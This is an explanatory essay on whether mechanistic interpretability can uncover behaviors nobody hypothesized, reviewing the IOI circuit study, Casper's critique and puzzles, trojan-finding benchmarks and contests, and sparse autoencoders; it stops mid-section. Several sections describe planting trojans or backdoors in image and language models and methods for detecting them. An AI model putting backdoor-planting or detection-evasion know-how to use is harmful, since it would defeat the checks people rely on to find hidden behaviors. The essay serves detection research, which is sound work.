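# Can mechanistic interpretability discover behaviors nobody hypothesized in advance?

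## The 2023 critique: explanations that start from a known behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does through its internal computations. A neural network uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training automatically adjusts the weights over and over to improve the outputs, so nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Each time the network runs, its parts also produce temporary values, called activations, and pass them along. Researchers can record activations, or overwrite them during a run to see how the output changes.

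Most modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence might copy a name from the beginning. A head's attention is how strongly it draws on each position. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task.

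What an investigation of a network achieves depends on how much the researchers knew when they began. Often they are explaining a known behavior, one they observed or chose before looking inside the network. For example, they may see a language model finish a sentence with the right name and want to know how it does so. In a blind test, they look for a planted behavior, which an examiner has put into the model without telling them what it is. The planted behavior is usually a trojan, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an examiner might train an image classifier to label any picture containing a certain sticker as a goldfish, then give the researchers the classifier without mentioning the sticker.

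An unsuspected behavior is one that nobody, including the developers, had proposed before the investigation. Go programs provide an example. In a May 2023 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan said that researchers had trained an opponent to beat the best Go-playing models, even though a human beginner could learn to beat that opponent within a day or two. The researchers found this weakness, which nobody had planted, by playing against the models rather than by explaining their internals.

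### The indirect object study

The standard example of explaining a known behavior is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They set out to explain how GPT-2 small correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

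A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. The team's main measure was the logit difference, the score for Mary minus the score for John. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which the team generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. That difference makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, although the right name's average probability among all possible tokens was only 49%.

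To find the heads responsible, the researchers used a technique they named path patching. They paired each test sentence with one that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", where no single name is the obvious answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the paired sentence, and let the replacement travel only along the direct path to the part of the network they were studying. If the logit difference fell, the head had been supplying information that the task needs.

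The team started at the output and worked backward. They found three heads in late layers that directly raise Mary's score. These "name mover" heads attend mostly to the indirect object and copy whatever name they attend to. When the team fed them names in a separate test, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John, the team used path patching on the inputs that direct their attention. This led to four heads in the middle layers, which attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first. Heads further back detect the repetition. Together, the heads in effect list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

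The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, in seven classes (the abstract for the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads). The paper describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model because it counts every head separately at every token position.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit alone still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. They then tested whether the circuit and the model would still have similar average logit differences after the same heads were removed from both, which should hold for any set of heads. It held for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that produced the largest gap found some where the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original effect, so the model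 has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A cruder circuit with fewer heads did better than the full one on the 87% test and just as badly on this search, which suggests the 87% is weak evidence of a full explanation.

Variengien later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps internal activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and measures how much of the behavior survives. About half of the logit difference survived, and only 22% when the hypothesis allowed fewer paths through the network. Variengien concluded that the explanation was not as good as the 87% had suggested, but that the paper's main claims were not in serious doubt. The study also never tried to explain the MLPs, a large part of the network that processes each position separately between the attention steps. The model cannot do the task when all but the first MLP are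 knocked out.

Every step of this work required a behavior that the researchers had already picked. They chose IOI partly because it has an algorithm a person can understand. Someone must choose which two names to compare before the logit difference means anything, and the three-name twins are useful only to someone who has already considered what information the task requires. An early version of the experiment failed to account for this. The team had averaged the knocked-out heads over ordinary IOI sentences, all of which repeat a name, so the averages still carried the fact that a name had been repeated. Knocking out the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to do little harm. The team openly acknowledged how it had selected the task, calling the approach "streetlight interpretability" and warning that behaviors under the streetlight are probably easier to interpret than most.

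Still, the search turned up mechanisms no one had expected. When the team knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. Most of these heads did something similar in the intact model, but with little effect on the answer. The team identified eight of these "backup" heads and guessed that they come from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. Two more heads consistently pushed the score of the right name down, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.

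The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to a new behavior. If the model finds Mary by discarding repeated names, then repeating Mary should confuse it. To test this, the researchers added the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not raise the error rate. The researchers had not set out to find this error, but predicted it from their explanation of a known behavior. The find is modest because the error is close to the behavior they had chosen to study, and they conceded that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. But it is the closest the study comes to discovering a behavior.

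The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the circuit maybe the third well-understood one in a real model. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because a one-token answer is easy to score and the findings can be compared with a published circuit. The explanation is now nearly as well known as the behavior. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including the numbers of individual heads, but credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the IOI circuit today may just be repeating its training data.

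### Casper's argument

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, criticized the whole approach, using the IOI study as one of several examples. The critique was part of the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", twelve blog posts in which he judged interpretability by whether it helps people find and fix faults in AI systems.

Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into two steps. Researchers generate a hypothesis about what the network is computing, perhaps as pseudocode or a diagram, and then test how well it matches the network's internal computations. He thought testing was tractable and considered causal scrubbing a promising method, but he thought generating the hypothesis was the hard part. In the interview with Filan, he compared it to old and difficult problems in computer science. Working from a description of the task is like program synthesis, where a machine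 writes a program to meet a specification. Working from examples of the network's inputs and outputs is like program induction, and working from its weights is like translating between programming languages. Automatic methods for all of these work poorly on large programs.

The difficulty of coming up with a hypothesis doesn't show up on easy tasks, because a person can supply one without any interpretability method. For IOI, a person can think of the algorithm in about a minute. Casper added that nobody should use deep learning on a problem if someone can easily write a program for it. Networks are useful for problems that people cannot program by hand, and he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to have mechanisms that are just as hard to guess.

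The hypotheses that worried him were about mechanisms, and the behaviors in his examples were already well known. He did not ask whether interpretability can find behaviors that nobody had hypothesized, but the two problems are connected. A team that picks a behavior because its mechanism is easy to guess has also decided, before examining the model, which behavior it will find.

Much of the critique is about how researchers choose what to show. Casper said that well-known papers on image networks show easily described pictures of what neurons respond to, while pictures from a deep layer of a typical network are much less clear. He also objected to picking a few neurons that seem to work together, out of a huge number of possible combinations, and telling a story about them without correcting for the other combinations that could have been picked. He considered the tasks toys: detecting curves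 in images, copying a word that followed an earlier mention of the current one, and adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Since the papers included no explanation of how these tasks were chosen, he suspected that some results could amount to trying many things and publishing the one that worked. This charge is only partly fair to the IOI team, which did publish its reasons, but its argument that a crisp, algorithmic task is easier to interpret supports his larger complaint.

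Casper's best argument against the IOI study is a single counterexample. Suppose Alice reminds Bob about Charlie's birthday and mentions that Charlie would like roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone, and the model must name the recipient. The recipe discards names that appear twice, which rules out both Bob and Charlie and leaves "Alice". When Casper ran a sentence like this through GPT-2 small, the model correctly answered "Charlie". The circuit therefore explains how the model handles a restricted set of sentences, not how it handles indirect objects in general.

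He also questioned whether a subnetwork that works in isolation explains much about how the full network works. Other researchers had shown that one can take a network with random weights, delete the weights that hurt performance on a task, and get a subnetwork that does the task. However, the trick with the extra "Mary" worked on the whole of GPT-2 small, which would be unlikely if the circuit were just an artifact of removing the rest of the network.

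Casper also praised the study's ablation tests, the knockouts described above, and said that among the papers he was criticizing, it had come closest to competitive work on debugging a model. He thought all of these papers made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms. But he worried that this kind of expert labor on one simple task does not scale to large systems. He concluded that AI safety groups working on mechanistic interpretability should work on automating hypothesis generation and prioritize nothing else in the field.

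### Replies

One commenter found the comparison with program synthesis possible but "far from obvious", and objected that science is full of toy problems whose solutions led to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper did not dispute this history. He answered that toy problems in this field may be a different, easier kind of problem because a person can guess the answer, and that toy work must at some point produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research. The later essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by arguing that deep causal theories always eventually transform science and engineering, but, like Casper, it urges researchers to work on problems that matter and not only toy ones.

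Another commenter thought full automation was too high a bar, because people are good at having ideas. The commenter cared more about how the human share of the work grows as networks do. It could stay constant, or grow with the logarithm of the network's size, so that every tenfold increase in size would add the same amount of labor. This is a sensible target, but the IOI study gives no evidence that anyone had reached it. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, they again found a few heads that directly affect the answer. Some of those heads did not attend to either name, and the team left that for later work.

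Filan questioned the comparison with program synthesis, because someone interpreting a network has the task description, the inputs and outputs, and every weight, which is more than a program synthesizer usually gets. He added that some tools can establish useful facts about a program without explaining all of it. Type checkers, for example, catch whole classes of error automatically. Casper liked the idea and said he knew of few examples of it for neural networks. Filan also mentioned a result he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that in the worst case someone can plant a trojan in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult problem in graph theory, even with full access to the weights. Filan saw this as a reason to build networks with a structure that people can interpret, and thought researchers might learn from toy problems which structures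 help.

Casper wanted a test that would not depend on anyone's view of toy problems in general, so in the next post of his sequence he set two puzzles on tasks he had chosen.

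## Casper's two puzzles and the trojan-finding contests

Casper published the puzzles in EIS VII, the seventh post of his sequence. Each was a small trained network, and entrants had to work out its labeling function, the rule Casper had used to label its training data. They could use any tools. To win, they had to send him a program for the rule and a mechanistic explanation of how the network does the task, with evidence. He and Nanda promised a total of $1,500 to charity. As far as Casper knew, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task the researchers had not picked themselves.

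Anyone could run the networks on any input, and for one of them Casper published a picture showing the correct label and the network's label for every possible input. Only the rule behind the behavior was secret. The puzzles therefore addressed his complaint about hand-picked tasks, but they could not show whether interpretability finds behaviors nobody has noticed. Entrants in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that was running in 2026, start with even more information. They know the task, such as counting the different symbols in a list of ten, and look only for the network's algorithm.

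Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both of Casper's puzzles in May 2023, though one solution came with reservations. They started at a hackathon and needed about 24 working hours for the core of each solution, then a few more days for tests and writing.

### The image puzzle

One puzzle was a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Casper's secret rule labeled about half of the images 1 and the rest 0, and the network got 95.58% of the test images right. As hints, he said the rule fits in one sentence and supplied a picture of a handwritten 1.

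Small networks can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote on their Transformer Circuits Thread that they had failed to understand MNIST networks with a hidden layer and eventually moved on to language models.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the 200 neurons just before the output. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to reduce each image's 200 activations to two numbers that kept about 90% of the variation. When they plotted these numbers, the images formed a V. Images that the network labeled 0 were at the corner and images it labeled 1 were along the two arms, so there seemed to be two different ways for an image to get the label 1.

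To find out what the arms meant, the pair generated the picture that would most excite each neuron. Many of the pictures looked like either a 1 or a 1 with light and dark reversed. Neurons with the 1-like pictures pushed images along the right arm, and neurons with the reversed pictures pushed them along the left. Casper's hint image was the furthest point on the right arm. The furthest image on the left arm was a 0, which didn't help at first. But when they reversed the light and dark in the hint image, the result lined up with the left arm.

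They found the exact formula by trial and error. It subtracts one half from every pixel of the hint image, multiplies each result by the matching pixel of the new image, and adds the products. The roughly 17,000 images with the highest scores and the 14,000 with the lowest get the label 1, and the 29,000 in between get 0. (One sentence in the summary of their write-up mistakenly gives both groups the label 0.) The formula's labels matched the network's on 96.2% of images.

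Casper had written the rule differently. He measured each image's L1 distance from the hint image, which is the sum of the differences between matching pixels, ignoring signs. Small and large distances got a 1 and medium distances a 0. The two versions are nearly the same rule. Suppose the hint image *t* is purely black and white, so that each pixel is 0 or 1, and the pixels of the new image *x* lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Where a pixel of *t* is 0, the difference is *x*. Where it is 1, the difference is 1 − *x*. The expression *t* − 2*x*(*t* − ½) covers both cases, and adding it up over all pixels gives

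distance = sum(*t*) − 2 *x*·(*t* − ½)

The last part, *x*·(*t* − ½), is Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's score. Since sum(*t*) never changes, a higher score always means a smaller distance, and a middle band of scores is also a middle band of distances. Here is the formula for a four-pixel hint image, *t* = (0, 1, 1, 0), whose sum is 2:

| New image *x* | Score | 2 − 2 × score | Distance, counted pixel by pixel |
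|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0), identical | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1, ½, 0), slightly faded | ¾ | ½ | 0 + 0 + ½ + 0 = ½ |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), half right | 0 | 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1), reversed | −1 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The first and last images are the extremes that would get a 1. The match is slightly off for real handwriting because it has some gray pixels. The formula also explains the 0 at the end of the left arm, because most of the ink in a 0 falls where a 1 has none.

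The pair then tested whether the network works this way. They sorted the 200 neurons into 48 "1" detectors, 31 "anti-1" detectors and 121 that do nothing. When they held the "1" detectors at their lowest value, the network's accuracy fell to chance on images resembling a 1 and hardly changed on the others. Holding down the "anti-1" detectors had the opposite effect. Under causal scrubbing, between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. That is a strong result, although a yes-or-no label is easier to preserve than a precise score like the logit difference in the IOI study.

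In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, his review of the results, Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he regretted including the hint image, which had let one person find the rule by playing with the network, without studying its internals. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. They may well have, since their neuron pictures already looked like 1s, but they used it to work out what the arms meant. The solution is good evidence that they understood the network, but weaker evidence that finding the rule required looking inside it.

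### The transformer puzzle

The other network was a one-layer transformer. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, followed by a fixed token, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it got 97.27% of the other half right.

Nobody was going to guess this rule in a minute, as a person can with IOI. It keeps a running total that starts at zero:

- Add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
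- Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
- Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- If the total is now below −3 and *y* is less than 133 − *x*, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise. For *x* = 10 and *y* = 50, the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so the label is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this in the network. They first froze each attention head at its average attention, and the network still gave its usual answer for 92.9% of pairs. With attention frozen, the activations at the last position are the sum of a fixed part, a contribution from *x* and a contribution from *y*. Only two directions in those activations mattered much. In each direction, the network adds a number for *x* to a number for *y* and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. It answers 1 only if both sums pass,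 and the MLP does little more than combine the two checks with this AND. Four lists of 114 numbers, one for *x* and one for *y* in each direction, therefore reproduced the full network's answers for 91.5% of pairs.

For causal scrubbing, the pair swapped activations freely as long as each filter stayed on the same side of its threshold. If one filter failed, they also let the other vary, because the answer should be 0 either way. The network still scored 94.1%, compared with 98.6% without the swaps. This tested how the filters determine the answer, but not how they get their values from *x* and *y*, which the pair checked separately.

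From this evidence, they argued that the network had never learned Casper's rule but had memorized the shapes in his picture in compressed form and filled the gaps from nearby points, so no study of its internals could recover the program. For example, the rule's remainder step depends only on *x*, so a list with one entry for each *x* can store its effect without any division.

Casper declared the puzzle solved, but "with an asterisk", because the solution didn't recover the program he had asked for. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider this a failure of mechanistic interpretability. They wanted to know what the network does, and doubted that the original rule would help anyone predict its behavior better. Casper agreed that the solution deserved to win, but took it as a warning that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, researchers who look for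 neat algorithms inside them will often be disappointed. Microscope AI, the idea of learning about the world by reading what a network has learned, would also be harder.

Both views are reasonable. An accurate explanation of a network does not have to include the rule that generated its training data, and an investigator who insisted on finding such a rule in this network would have been wrong about it. But four long lists of numbers are a less useful explanation than a short program, and larger networks may need far more lists.

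A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, disputed the claim that the network has no coherent algorithm. It divided Casper's picture into rows, one for each *x*, and found that every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s and then 1s. Some neurons push the left or right part of a row toward one label, and others push the whole row. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 matched the network's answers 98.7% of the time. The post also found that attention matters more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. With every head frozen except one, agreement with the full network rose from 92.9% to 97.1%.

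Casper found the case compelling and offered another $500 to charity. He noted that the two solutions give "fairly different pictures" of the same process. The post's author was not certain of the new explanation, but pointed out that if it is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the error. The author later suggested that the two may be partly compatible, since a network could follow a pattern for each row and still interpolate where the pattern changes. Even so, people with the entire network and all of its answers could not settle which explanation was correct.

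### The trojan benchmark

Entrants could see what the network did in the puzzles, but with a trojan the behavior is hidden too. Casper, Li and colleagues based a benchmark on trojans in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) because the examiner knows the right answer but the investigator has to search for it, as an engineer searches for an unknown bug.

They especially criticized tools that depend on a dataset. Many interpretability tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. Such a tool cannot reveal that forks make a network answer "cicada" unless the user already has a picture with a fork in it, and a user who has one can run the network and see the wrong answer. The team tested 16 of these tools on images that did contain triggers, and most did little better, if at all, than a simple program that marks edges.

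The alternative is feature synthesis, which creates an image from scratch. For example, a program can start with noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's score for "cicada". If the network has learned to associate forks with cicadas, something like a fork may appear in the image, even if the user never thought of forks.

To compare such methods, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier by training it further on altered data. There were four of each kind:

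- **Patch trojans** respond to a small picture pasted into the image. The team pasted each patch into about one in 3,000 training images and changed the label. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Style trojans** respond to the look of the whole image, such as a texture like elephant skin. The team restyled and relabeled images at the same rate.
- **Natural feature trojans** respond to an ordinary object. The team changed the labels of about one in 1,500 images, choosing ones that already contained the object. This is how forks came to mean "cicada".

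Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and half worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The patch and style trojans worked at least 82% of the time, but the natural feature trojans worked only 31% to 43% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The team then ran nine synthesis methods, two of them new, and showed each method's pictures to a separate group of 100 people. For each trojan, participants saw ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best single method adjusts the internal values of an image generator until the generator produces patches that fool the classifier. People who saw its pictures identified the trigger 47% of the time on average. Another group saw the pictures from all nine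 methods and scored highest, at 49%, though this was not significantly better than 47%.

Results varied widely around that average. With all the pictures available, people identified the natural feature triggers 81% of the time on average and the patches 58%, but the styles only 7.5%, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark also makes discovery easier than it would be in practice, because the methods were given the wrong answer to aim for and people only had to recognize the trigger in a list.

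The methods closest to mechanistic interpretability did poorly. Two of the nine picked the neurons inside the network that most affected the target answer, then made pictures of what those neurons respond to. They averaged 12% and 24%, compared with 12% and 37% when the same two techniques were applied directly to the output for the target answer. Casper and colleagues suggested that a trigger usually involves many neurons together, and that individual neurons also produce distracting pictures unrelated to it. These results count against the simple approach of examining important neurons one by one, but they don't rule out better ways of studying the internals.

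### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record with a new method. They could also try "by any means necessary" to find the secret triggers of four more natural feature trojans. Entrants looking for these triggers had the network and the wrong answer each one caused, but no list of possible triggers.

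Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, revealed that spoons triggered "lawn mower", carrots "drum", chairs "coho salmon" and potted plants "punching bag". Two of the five entries found all four:

| Entry | Triggers found | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 | Trained an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer |
| Nicolson | 4 | Measured the network's sensitivity to a long list of words |
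| Moore and colleagues | 3 | Synthesized a patch, described it in words, then redrew it more realistically |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 | Synthesized whole images that strongly produce the wrong answer |
| Nguyen | 1 | Synthesized patches, then found natural images with similar activations |

Yun's team also set a new record in the main contest. Their generator makes patches, pastes them into images and learns from how highly the network then scores the target answer. Another term in the training objective keeps the patches from looking like the target. When the trigger is a carrot and the target is a drum, for example, a picture of a drum would not help the investigator identify the trigger. The method uses the network's internals only to work out how to adjust the patches, and it produces a picture of the trigger without explaining how the network detects it.

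*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses the internals more directly. It starts with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, and trains a linear map from that space to the activations of the network under study. The map turns a word such as "spoon" into a direction in those activations. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of the score for an answer such as "lawn mower" measures how much a small step toward "spoon" would raise that score. At the last layer before the output, the gradient is the answer's weights, so the test needs no images once the map is trained.

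For the competition, Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each of the classifier's categories, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each word than an ordinary network was. This is the closest any winning entry came to mechanistic interpretability, although it finds an association without tracing the circuit that produces it. It gets around Casper's problem of generating hypotheses by testing a great many with little effort, but a person or a language model still has to put the right word on the list. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, third of four in the main contest, where entries had to help other people recognize the triggers.

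Nicolson and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays. They trained a network on data that excluded every patient with a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that the network could learn to look for devices instead of the collapsed lung itself. Of the 50 sentences most strongly linked to a collapsed lung in this network, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 of 50 in a network trained on the full data. Nobody had planted the association in the second network, so it may have learned the shortcut by itself. But the method is noisy, and the researchers could not tell whether unexpected results like these came from the network or from their tool.

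Both top entries in the competition used an ordinary network for comparison. Nicolson compared sensitivities to words, and Yun's team compared which classes the two networks confused. The same approach helped in a later language-model contest run by Jane Street, a trading firm. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* reports finding the trigger for one of three large models by comparing its weights with those of the original model. An investigator who has only the suspect network can't make these comparisons.

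Methods that search for inputs also did better in larger tests. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a set of blind contests on image networks. With the help of hints, methods based on adversarial attacks, which look for inputs that make a network fail, gave the right answer every time. Other methods were less consistent. IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began a program on trojan detection in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes working backward to a trigger as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but worked much less well on large models.

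The program also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that networks had learned from ordinary training data and that an attacker could exploit like planted trojans. Reese and colleagues say some of the program's methods can help find and fix such flaws. Their example is a network that always associates cows with grass, a flaw that nobody planted but that researchers have long known to look for.

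## Sparse autoencoders and the search without a hypothesis

Nicolson's method in the trojan competition needed a ready-made list of words, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as a place or a grammatical form. The SAE is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite the larger model's activations as combinations of a few of these features.

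SAE research began from the view that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so studying a model one neuron at a time would reveal little. It also relies on the fact that internet text as a whole covers an enormous number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few.

### How an SAE works

Suppose a model's activation at some point is two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

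1. The encoder scores each feature. In this example it multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products, which gives 3, 4 and 5.
2. The encoder then sets most of the scores to zero. One common design keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. If it keeps only one, the result is (0, 0, 5), the sparse code.
3. The decoder multiplies each direction by its value in the code and adds up the results. Here that is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original activation.

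Training adjusts the encoder and the directions over many activations so that the reconstructions get closer to the originals. Another design sets no fixed number of features and adds a penalty for using them:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *z* is the code. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the values in the code, ignoring signs, times λ, a number that researchers choose to set how much sparsity matters. With λ = 0.1, some possible codes for (3, 4) compare like this:

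| Code *z* | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The top two codes both rebuild the activation exactly, and the penalty favors the one that uses a single feature.

Researchers can train an SAE without naming any concepts in advance, but the features it learns have no names, so human guesses come back afterward, starting with the labels. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label a feature. Researchers show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the strongly activating texts have in common. They can then check the label by having a language model look for the concept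 in other texts. For an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, the labels ranged from complaints about congressional inaction to people named Katie or Kathryn.

There are usually too many features to study them all, so researchers also have to choose which ones to look at. They often pick a behavior and rank the features by their effect on it, which means they need a behavior to start with. And researchers can learn little about a model's behavior from a feature alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into all of its answers. This showed that the feature could cause behavior, but the researchers had created that behavior themselves.

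### Casper's ten predictions

Anthropic's researchers first found understandable features in a small one-layer transformer. In a May 2024 paper, they reported finding them in a large model too, where some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. Earlier that month, Casper had published ten predictions about the paper.

By his count, the paper did three of the ten. The third was a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, which he counted because of the paper's work on identifying specific features relevant to safety. The seven it missed included finding and removing a harmful behavior at least as well as other methods could.

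Casper scored the paper at −0.74 and said it had underperformed his expectations. The paper gained 1 − *p* points for each prediction it fulfilled and lost *p* points for each one it missed, where *p* was the probability Casper had given that prediction. The total is therefore the number of predictions fulfilled minus the sum of all the probabilities. Casper had expected about 3.74 of the ten to be fulfilled and three were, so the shortfall was small. He had also given each of those three a probability above 50% and each of the other seven a probability below 50%, so little in the paper can have surprised him.

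His larger objection was that the paper relied on hand-picked examples, which he had long criticized in circuits research, and did not compare SAEs with other methods. In the comments he suggested choosing a list of edits in advance and then using SAEs to make them. He called the experiments brilliant, but had begun to wonder whether Anthropic's approach was driven more by looking useful for safety than by being useful.

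One commenter thought this was too harsh. They argued that it was important to learn whether the technique works on large models, since people could reasonably have argued that it would do worse there, or better. They added that independent researchers can run some of the tests Casper wanted but can't run the scaling experiment. This is a fair defense, because a method that works only on toy models can't find anything in a model that people use. The scaling result was therefore necessary for discovery, though it didn't itself reveal how the model behaves.

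### Circuits made of features

Casper liked *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) better. He set out to find flaws in the paper but came to think it could move the field in a good direction. Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits in Pythia-70M, a small language model, from SAE features instead of whole attention heads.

Researchers can find the features that matter for an output by changing each feature's value and measuring how the output changes, much as the IOI team did with heads. There were too many features to test individually, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. For example, if the score rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in a feature, lowering that feature by 3 has an estimated effect of −0.6. They used a more accurate version that takes the gradient at ten points between the old value and the new one.

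The SAEs did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. The team kept these errors in its circuits as unexplained parts. On a task of matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favors the SAEs because one error term can carry far more information than one neuron.

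The team then used a circuit to repair a classifier. It trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of the job. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. The researchers read through them, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the job, such as ones that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and switched those off. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

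| Classifier | Matches job | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match a person's gender about 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that without any data that separated gender from job, which most methods for this problem need. When the team tried the same thing with neurons, it could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

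In principle, someone could use this method to remove a cue nobody had thought of, if they recognized it from its features. In the experiment, though, the researchers knew about the gender cue because they had set up the data to contain it.

Another part of the study comes closer to a search without a hypothesis. The researchers ran Pythia-70M on ordinary text and used a clustering algorithm to group places in the text where the model's activations or gradients were similar. They treated each cluster as a behavior and used a program to find a feature circuit for it. Because this process was almost fully automatic, the thousands of behaviors it produced circuits for were not picked for being easy to explain.

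One cluster contained predictions of the next item in a sequence. Its circuit showed that the model combined at least two mechanisms, a general one for counting up and narrower ones that respond to patterns such as "A3" followed later by another "A". In another cluster, the model predicted the word "to", also through two different mechanisms. The clusters alone did not show these details. But counting up and continuing repeated patterns were already among the best-studied behaviors of language models, and Marks and colleagues called the evaluation of their clusters and circuits an open problem. They did not measure how many of the thousands of clusters captured new behaviors, or behaviors anyone would care about.

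### New ideas from a chess program

Later in 2024, Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigor. The third tier was for demonstrations on toy or hand-picked tasks, and he put *Sparse Feature Circuits* near the top of it. The fourth was for tools that do something useful that other methods can't easily match. He thought one study had barely reached that tier, and he called it perhaps the most impressive interpretability research so far. He thought no work had yet reached the fifth tier, which was for research with a net benefit to safety.

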